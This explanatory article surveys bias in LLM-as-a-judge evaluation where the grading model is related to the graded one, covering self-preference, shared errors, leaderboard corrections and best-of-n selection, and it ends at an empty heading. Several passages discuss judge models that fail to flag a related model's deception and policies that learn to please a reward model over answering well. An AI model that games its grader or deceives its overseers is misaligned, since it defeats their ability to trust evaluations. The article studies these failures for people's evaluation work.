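# When the evaluator is also a contestant in AI alignment evaluations

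## The ways a grading model can overlap with what it grades

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using one large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), called the judge, to grade what other models, called the contestants, write. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on leaderboards, to give feedback during training and to test alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The strong models that tend to make good judges are also the ones people most want graded. So the judge is often a contestant too, or closely related to one, and its grades may partly reflect that relationship.

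### Why models grade models

A program can grade some output by running code against a set of tests or checking the final number in a math problem. Most of what people ask of a chatbot can't be checked this way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. One of them asks for an engaging travel post about Hawaii, and no simple program can tell a good post from a dull one.

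Human readers can grade answers, but they are slow and cost money. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in its first nine months. This approach works for a public ranking, but it is too expensive for a developer who wants to compare many versions of a model.

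The argument for using a judge instead is that it agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, picked the same winner as a human expert in 85% of MT-Bench comparisons where neither called a tie. Two human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%.

### Three formats for a grade

In a head-to-head comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and names a winner or a tie. The order of the answers often affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 24%. The usual remedy is to run the comparison twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

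The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of contestants, so many benchmarks compare every contestant with one fixed opponent, the reference model. A contestant's win rate is then the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to the reference model's. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, uses 805 prompts and lets the judge express degrees of preference:

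win rate(m, b) = 100 × the average over prompts x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

Here z_m is the contestant's answer, z_b is the reference model's answer, and f is the probability the judge assigns to the contestant's answer being better. A reference model matched against itself scores exactly 50%.

In numerical scoring, the judge rates one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. This takes less compute, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and the scores may shift with a different judge.

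A rubric breaks the grade into yes-or-no criteria, which the judge checks one by one. Some criteria are as simple as "no commas", while others require considerable judgment, such as those about tone in HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants with 48,562 criteria across 5,000 conversations. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a rubric avoids two problems with other grading methods, that the order of the answers can affect the judge's choice and that the meaning of a score such as 7 is unclear.

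Grades also feed into training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. A reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. A biased leaderboard judge gives readers wrong scores, but a biased reward model has a more lasting effect because the policy learns whatever earns a high score.

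### Where the overlaps occur

A judge can overlap with a contestant even when it isn't grading its own answers. The two may belong to the same model family, a set of models by one developer that share a name, a design and much of their training data. The judge may also have generated text used to train the contestant, since developers often train a smaller "student" model on text from a stronger one. When the stronger model or a related one grades the student, the scores can be inflated, an effect that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call "preference leakage" in *Preference Leakage*.

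In training, the overlap can be deliberate. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) lists reward modeling and constitutional AI among the methods in which language models supervise themselves and each other. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, replaces some human feedback with a language model's judgments, based on a written set of principles.

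Overlap can also occur in debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Debate is meant to let a weaker judge supervise stronger systems. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with language models as both debaters and judges.

| Overlap | Example | What makes the grade suspect |
|---|---|---|
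| The judge is a contestant | Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 to judge six chatbots, including those same three | The judge grades its own answers along with its rivals' |
| The judge is the reference model | In the AlpacaEval version of Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo writes the opposing answers and also picks the winners | Every contestant competes against the judge's own text |
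| The judge or reward model is a relative of the policy | In constitutional AI, one of the methods that Panickssery and colleagues list, a language model's verdicts help train a model of the same lineage | The policy may learn to please its relative instead of to answer well |
| The judge wrote the training data | Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts, then used GPT-4o as a judge | The student may have picked up the judge's style and formatting |
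| The judge shares a model with the debaters | Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters and, in some runs, for the judge as well | The judge may have the same blind spots as both debaters |

Only one of the four judges in the debate experiments, GPT-3.5, came from a different developer than the debaters. The other three, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma 7B, are Google models.

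In an extreme version of the problem, found in research on search engines, the grading model can be part of the system it grades. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, took search systems from a 2024 competition and reordered their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a document is. Human assessors agreed that the reordering helped, but when Umbrela also did the grading, its scores greatly exaggerated the improvement. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1, while human grades put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72.

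### Merit, shared mistakes and favoritism

Suppose a judge ranks its own answer first. That alone says little about bias, because the answer may simply be better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested how often models are right when they prefer their own answers. They had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven others, on math, factual and coding questions with known solutions, and looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family chose its own answer on the math problems, it was right about 97% of the time. On the factual and coding questions, that model and a large Llama model from Meta were right 81% to 89% of the time when they chose their own answers.

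The same Qwen model looks much worse on the math pairs where its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. It still voted for itself in 86% of them. The two figures are compatible because a judge that almost always picks itself can look nearly unbiased if it is nearly always right. Suppose a judge has the right answer in 96 pairs out of 100 and always votes for itself in those. In the other four, it votes for itself 86% of the time, which adds about 3.4 votes. Of its roughly 99.4 votes for itself, 96, or about 97%, are correct.

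Errors like those 3.4 votes can occur without favoritism, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will pass that answer whoever wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random.

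They then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked errors as correct when it had made the same ones, and in some cases it greatly overrated models from its own provider. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. The judges were given only multiple-choice selections, which have no writing style to recognize, so recognition cannot explain the result.

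A judge can also pick up a mistake from the answer it is grading. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed incorrect math answers in 14 of 20 trials, and in at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and was then shown that solution as a reference.

A judge from another company can still share the mistakes of the model it grades. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but so do more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap with a different kind of grader. Two vendors' "decision models", which check rubrics faster and more cheaply than a language model, agreed with language-model judges more than those judges agreed with the reference labels.

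What remains is favoritism in the ordinary sense, where the judge prefers an answer because it is the judge's own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to isolate it with a substitution. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and recorded the probability that it voted for that answer against a given opponent. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and asked again:

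Δs = s(judge's own poor answer) − s(another model's poor answer)

Here, s is the probability of a vote for that answer. If the judge is merely confused by hard questions, it should be about as likely to vote for either one, and Δs should be near zero. Across 16 models and 9 datasets, the substitute answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

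That is a large correction, but Δs may still reflect more than favoritism. The substitution ensures that both answers are poor, but not that they contain the same error. A judge that gets 12 when it grades the question will probably rate its own wrong answer of 12 higher than another model's wrong answer of 15, even if authorship has no effect on its ratings.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants, and family bias is the same tendency toward output from related models. Both terms describe an error in the grade without identifying its cause, which could be favoritism or the judge making the same mistake as the model it grades. Preferring its own or a related model's answer is not an error when that answer is better.

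### The 2023 report of "self-enhancement"

Almost as soon as researchers began using models as judges, they suspected the models of favoring their own answers. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and looked for the effect in their MT-Bench data. Six models answered the benchmark's 80 questions. Three models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged the answers. The researchers computed each model's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties, and compared the rate under each model judge with the rate under the human judges.

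GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did. For Claude-v1 the excess was 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself.

The judges also favored some models other than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the paper says the study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and the researchers saw no easy way to do that.

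The caution seems right. Comparing judges with human voters helps rule out the possibility that the answers a judge prefers are simply better, if one trusts the humans to recognize the better answer. It doesn't distinguish favoritism from shared mistakes, or from a taste that the judge happens to share with several contestants. The 10% and 25% figures are best read as an early sign of a problem.

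### Why alignment grades are especially exposed

All the attempts above to tell merit from bias need a gold label, a verdict that researchers treat as correct. Chen and colleagues used known solutions, Kim and colleagues answer keys, and Zheng and colleagues human votes. Pombal and colleagues observe that gold labels are usually missing, which is why people turn to judges.

Alignment grades often can't be checked against an objective answer. System logs can show that an AI agent deleted a file, but deciding whether its later account of the deletion was a lie, a mistake or a clumsy summary takes interpretation. Tools such as Anthropic's Petri and Bloom, which score models for behaviors like deception, leave that kind of question to a judge model. If the judge and the model being graded come from the same developer, they have probably learned similar ideas of what counts as acceptable. A good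 grade could then reflect those shared ideas rather than good behavior, and the grade alone would not show which.

Pombal and colleagues found that judges graded their own output more leniently even when a program could verify every criterion. With such criteria, they could count the judges' errors. No program can verify the criteria in HealthBench, so there they used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. They found stronger self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. Li and colleagues likewise report that preference leakage is worse on subjective questions. Neither group measured deception or sabotage, so this is only indirect evidence about alignment grades, but it suggests that those grades are among the more vulnerable to bias.

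The MT-Bench paper "largely neglects safety", by its own account, but expected that similar methods would work for honesty and harmlessness with a modified prompt. Validating the result is harder than modifying the prompt, because the 85% agreement figure came from asking people which of two answers they preferred, and people reading a transcript may not be able to tell whether a model has deceived them.

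## What theory predicts about the size and direction of the bias

A judge's tie to a contestant could lower every score on a leaderboard, raise only a few, or do little harm until someone optimizes against the judge. Three simple models show when to expect each outcome and roughly how large the effect could be. The worked examples use invented numbers.

### A bonus for the judge's own answers

Suppose the judge is also the reference model, and it adds a constant bonus, b, to its own answers. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. A win rate of p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. If p is the win rate an unbiased judge would give, the biased judge gives a win rate with

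log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) − b

Contestant A is exactly as good as the reference model, so it should win 50% of the time, but when b is 0.4 it wins 40.1%. Contestant B should win 46% but wins 36.3%. Both lose about ten percentage points, so A stays ahead. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how evaluators' errors affect decisions, makes the general point that a bias that moves every model's score equally cannot change the winner.

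Now suppose B is a relative of the judge, and its answers are similar enough to the judge's to recover 0.3 log-odds of the bonus. B's penalty shrinks to 0.1, its win rate rises to 43.5%, and it overtakes A. Whatever the size of b, B passes A whenever it recovers more than the true gap between them, which is 0.16 log-odds. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a version of this for any trait a judge favors, and add that collecting more comparisons never corrects the order.

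Even when no contestant is related to the judge, the ranking is sure to be preserved only if each contestant's chance of winning is the same on every prompt. Suppose contestant C should win 50% of the time on every prompt, while D should win 90% of the time on half the prompts and 6% on the rest, for an average of 48%. With a bonus b of 0.4, C drops to 40.1% but D drops only to 44.9%, which puts D ahead. D drops less because the bonus flips few verdicts when one answer is clearly better.

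Measured bonuses are about as large as these invented ones. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge answers from all four, with no model judging its own. A judge from the contestant's family added about 0.27 to 0.30 in log-odds, or 6.7 percentage points. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval snapshot. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate GPT-4's bonus for its own provider's models on MT-Bench at 0.41 but give no confidence interval. The bonus can also be negative. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that one small Llama judge underrated its own output.

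These estimates are hard to get from a single judge, because a relative that receives a bonus and a relative that is better produce the same verdicts. Adding any amount to the relative's quality and subtracting it from the bonus leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about how to divide the two. They studied a preference for elaborate answers, but the algebra is the same for family membership. The estimate by Katoch and colleagues seems to have this problem, since they describe their data as GPT-4's verdicts. If no other judge contributed, the 0.41 depends on the assumptions built into the fitting procedure.

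Awuni and colleagues separate bias from answer quality by holding the contestant fixed and changing the judge. For example, they compare the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with the other three judges' support for the same answers. The more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own model's answers and its support for other answers, gave Qwen a bias of 0.160 and Yi a bias of −0.004, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the contestant held fixed, both have a bias of 0.076. This method would still count a preference shared by all four judges as quality.

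### Mistakes the judge shares

The second model has no favoritism in it. A contestant answers 20% of the items wrong. The judge works out its own answer to each item and passes whatever matches. A related judge makes the same mistake on 60% of the items the contestant got wrong, and an unrelated judge on 30%. If both judges are right wherever the contestant is right, then

score = accuracy + error rate × share of errors the judge repeats

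The related judge reports 80 + 12 = 92%, and the unrelated one 80 + 6 = 86%.

The six-point difference can hide a large difference in quality. If the related judge repeats only 30% of an unrelated model's mistakes, that model would have to cut its error rate from 20% to about 11.4% to score the same as the related model.

When the behavior is rare, the bias is small in percentage points but large relative to the true rate. If a model deceives in 2% of transcripts and the judge labels 60% of those harmless, the reported rate is 0.8%. If the judge labeled only 30% of them harmless, the reported rate would be 1.4%.

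Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges score similar models higher. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Their measure, called CAPA, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

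CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that have the same average probabilities of a correct answer as the real pair and spread the remainder evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and the maximum is 1. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas an older measure, error consistency, treats two models that are always wrong as identical even when their wrong answers differ.

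In the worked example, suppose both judges are right on 88% of the items and each item has four options. The related judge then has a CAPA of 0.72 with the contestant, and the unrelated judge has a CAPA of 0.51.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. They measured each model's similarity to the judge separately, by computing CAPA from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that could reflect accuracy, because weak models are less similar to strong judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama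 model's, though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. The shared-mistakes model predicts the same correlation even if the judge has no such preference. If a judge grades by checking answers against its own, its score for a contestant is their rate of agreement, which CAPA is also built from. The experiment also doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues say that would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

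### How far errors overlap in practice

The 60% and 30% in the example are based on the assumption that related models share many more mistakes than unrelated ones do. Several studies have measured the difference, usually as a correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that both models fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers 21 judge configurations checking labels for e-commerce data, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images.

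| Study | Error correlation within families | Error correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Models from the same family share more errors, but unrelated models also share many. In Kohli's data, each of the three most correlated pairs matched models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The family difference was larger, at 0.11, when the same judges picked the better of two answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family difference on rough numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

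Kim and colleagues provide the figures closest to what the model needs, because they counted identical wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 12.7% expected by chance. Coming from the same company added 6.6 points to that rate, and 2.2 points on the other leaderboard they studied. Put 6.6 points into the worked example and the related judge's advantage is about 1.3 points instead of six. (Relatives may also miss the same questions more often, which would add to it.)

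So the example probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary family tie between models, though perhaps not of a close one. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A policy and a reward model that start from the same base model could be closer to that case than to the average for models from the same company.

Models from different developers may also be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports excess agreement of 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Its newer models were also mostly closed frontier models, so age may not explain the difference. Tieman and Markou (2026),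 in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest choosing models by measured difference instead of by provider. They measured how well two models' responses to open-ended prompts compress together, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Pairs whose responses differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, but the relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22).

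Two unrelated models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, which is a serious objection to the whole literature on shared errors. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used, and estimated each question's difficulty. On one leaderboard, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models still clustered by developer and family. The first result is ambiguous because Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own failures, so a blind spot shared by all the models would make the affected questions look hard. Kohli instead measured difficulty by disagreement among 100 human annotators, and it explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on the main dataset and what independent judges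 would have achieved.

A judge that makes the same mistake as a contestant will accept the wrong answer whether the cause is a hard question or common training data. The objection therefore matters less for the judge's scores than for family bias, since difficulty alone would make related and unrelated judges equally lenient.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a result closer to alignment grading, from judges who looked for the step at which an AI agent went wrong in 60 failed runs. The judges fell into two groups, one that placed the mistake early and another, including GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3, that placed it later and more often reported no mistake.

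### Selecting outputs with a biased judge

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n drafts and a judge selects the one it scores highest. A bias that raises every draft's score equally doesn't affect the selection, but a bias that raises some scores more than others can change it, such as a bias toward phrasing close to the judge's own.

Let the judge's score be quality plus taste. Suppose the two are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 across drafts. Arbuzov gives the amount by which the judge overrates the winner, on average:

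overestimate = √(V × (1 − λ)) × m_n

V is the variance of the judge's error, here 1. λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, here one half. m_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. The average overestimate is 0 with one draft, 0.73 with 4, 1.25 with 16, and 1.66 with 64. The judge's taste is the same in each case, but choosing the top-scoring draft from a larger set favors drafts that benefit more from that taste.

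Halving the spread of the taste cuts the overestimate at 16 drafts from 1.25 to 0.39, so even a partial reduction in bias helps a lot. The overestimate grows only slowly with more drafts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that m_n approaches √(2 ln n), and doubling the overestimate from its level at 16 drafts would take roughly 3,000 drafts.

In this example, selection still helps because quality rises by as much as the overestimate does. But if the judge's taste runs against quality and varies enough to outweigh it, selecting from more drafts makes the winner worse while its score goes up. Real scores may also depart from the bell curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares reward models with the "gold" scores they are meant to predict, and shows that gold scores depart from the curve especially at the extremes, where selection operates.

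Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it changes the policy and doesn't depend on a draft that happens to score well. Shared mistakes can limit what a model learns from another's labels. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the students improved less where student and teacher made similar mistakes (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the accuracy gap).

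### Predictions an experiment can check

Under the bonus model, if an experimenter kept the judge but replaced the reference model with an equally good one unrelated to the judge, A would return to 50%. B would keep its 0.3 bonus and score 53.5%, so the ranking would still be wrong. Replacing the judge with one unrelated to any of the models should restore the correct scores, 50% for A and 46% for B. The reference model's bonus should also lower a contestant's score less on lopsided prompts, by about four points where the contestant ought to win 90% of the time, compared with ten where it ought to win half.

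If shared mistakes are responsible, giving the judge a correct answer key should bring both the 92% and the 86% down to 80%. The judge should also pass a given wrong answer equally often whoever wrote it. For alignment grades, an experimenter could create the key by instructing a model to deceive in certain transcripts.

The optimization model predicts that the gap between the judge's scores and an unrelated grader's will widen with n, in proportion to m_n. Part of any such gap will be luck, because verdicts vary from one run to the next. Regrading the winners with the same judge should remove the luck but leave the effect of the judge's own preferences. Regrading them with a grader that doesn't share those preferences should remove both.

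## Leaderboards whose judge is also the reference model

AlpacaEval 2 fits the bonus model because GPT-4 Turbo both writes the reference answers and picks the winners. Arena-Hard-Auto came close at its release in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo compared every contestant with an older GPT-4. The bonus model predicts changes in rank mainly where the judge also favors a related model among the contestants. The 2023 and 2024 scores below are for models that have since been overtaken, so they are useful only as evidence about the two methods.

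### How AlpacaEval 2 computes a win rate

The benchmark's 805 instructions resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. The contestant and GPT-4 Turbo each answer all of them. The judge compares each pair of answers, presented in random order, and assigns a probability that the contestant's is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

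That number depended heavily on the length of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.3% against its own ordinary answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term is the general gap between the contestant m and the reference model b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The third term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions (γ_x). The procedure estimates these difficulties once, from all the models together, and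 then fits the other coefficients separately for each contestant, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

The procedure calculates the corrected win rate by deleting the length term, converting the remaining log-odds into a probability for each instruction, and averaging those probabilities. The result estimates how often the contestant would have won if both answers had been the same length.

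A developer could try to exploit the length correction by cutting every answer to a few characters except the ones that were clearly winning. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and adjust for them. GPT-4 answers truncated this way had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the correction raised to 25.9%. A small penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ brought that down to 12.2%, so the trick still partly works.

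With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the different prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the reference's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places.

None of this removes self-preference. The regression can separate length from quality because each contestant writes some answers that are longer than the reference's and some that are shorter. It can't separate authorship from quality, because authorship doesn't vary in this way. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every reference answer, so a constant bonus for its own text is included in θ_b, and a bonus for a related model is included in that model's θ_m. The formula treats both bonuses as quality. Dubois and colleagues suggest handling other biases by adding terms to the regression, which could work for a bias toward bulleted lists, but a term for authorship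 would need verdicts from a second judge.

The correction also improved agreement with human voters at first. In 2024 it raised the Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) repeated the comparison with 23 models and found that the correction no longer helped, with a correlation of 0.761 for the raw win rate and 0.746 for the corrected one. The different set of models could explain part of the drop from the 2024 figures.

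### How Arena-Hard-Auto works

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built this benchmark from 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt for seven qualities, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. They then took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500. The judge therefore also helped select the prompts. This probably matters little, because a version that used Llama 3 70B to score the prompts matched the human ranking equally well in a test on ten models.

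Grading takes four steps:

1. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt.
2. It compares the contestant's answer with the reference model's and gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.
3. It repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per contestant.
4. A Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into a strength for each contestant. In this model, the difference between two strengths is the log-odds that one beats the other. The strengths then give win rates against the reference, and resampling the verdicts gives a confidence interval.

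Writing its own answer first should help the judge catch mistakes it would otherwise miss, as it did for GPT-4 in the math trials by Zheng and colleagues. But if the judge's answer is wrong, a contestant that makes the same mistake will look right.

A later option, style control, extends the AlpacaEval correction for length to headers, bold type and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control. Like the AlpacaEval correction, style control has no term for authorship.

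The judges have changed since 2024. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and its judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a directory entry for the software. The reference model is probably OpenAI's o3-mini, which scores exactly 50 in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a third-party list of results. If so, GPT-4.1 still compares contestants with a model from its own developer, while Gemini 2.5 shares a developer only with Google's contestants. AlpacaEval seems to have changed less, and studies from 2025 still describe GPT-4 Turbo as its reference.

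### GPT and Claude rankings against human votes

Li, Chiang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 Turbo favored OpenAI's models over Anthropic's. They took the human ranking from Chatbot Arena's hard prompts and counted how many places each model moved when GPT-4 Turbo judged instead.

| Model | Places gained (+) or lost (−) under GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | +1 |
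| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | +1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | +1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 |

The GPT models gained 0.6 places on average. For the Claude models the paper prints an average of −0.8, but the four shifts average −1.0. (The printed figure is what one gets by dividing by five.)

The shifts are small and in the direction family bias would produce, but they are weak evidence of it. The comparison covers only nine models and has no confidence intervals. The shifts also aren't independent, since a GPT model that overtakes a Claude model produces both a gain and a loss. GPT-4 Turbo's own shift of zero isn't evidence for or against self-preference, because it was already first and could not rise. When the researchers added Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge, both averages changed sign.

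### Rescoring with a different judge

Dubois and colleagues rescored part of AlpacaEval with two other judges. GPT-4 Turbo remained the reference model, so only the judge changed. These are the contestants' corrected win rates, in percent, with one row for each judge:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
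| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

No model changed rank, and all three judges put GPT-4 Turbo first. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-bias exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

The evidence for self-bias in this table is less clear than it looks. Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it also scored every other model higher. In log-odds, it raised its own score by 0.54 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 0.53. A judge that struggles to distinguish answers will push every win rate toward 50%, which could explain most of the increase. Claude 3 Opus is a better candidate for self-bias, since it raised its own score slightly and lowered the other three.

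The table also provides a rough test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, favors the reference answers, which it wrote. If it favored them strongly, contestants should do better under other judges. All four did better under Mistral Large, but three of the four did worse under Claude 3 Opus.

The closest pair is Mistral Large and the older GPT-4. The older GPT-4 was 2.5 points behind Mistral Large when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 7.7 points behind when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, which is related to neither model. That fits family bias, but the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't, because its gap to Mistral Large was slightly smaller under Claude 3 Opus than under GPT-4 Turbo.

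Larger comparisons suggest that a judge's ability matters more than which models it is related to. On Arena-Hard-Auto, Gemini 1.5 Pro's ranking of 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.952 with the human ranking, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 0.932. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.770 and Llama 3 70B 0.705, though neither had any tie to the GPT-4 reference. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve judges on 18 models, using the prompts of both benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B came very close to GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.901 against 0.911 on the AlpacaEval prompts and 0.934 against 0.938 on the Arena-Hard prompts. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.486 and 0.841. However, a correlation doesn't show which models moved, so a judge could match the human ranking well overall and still place related models a little too high.

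### Swapping the reference model

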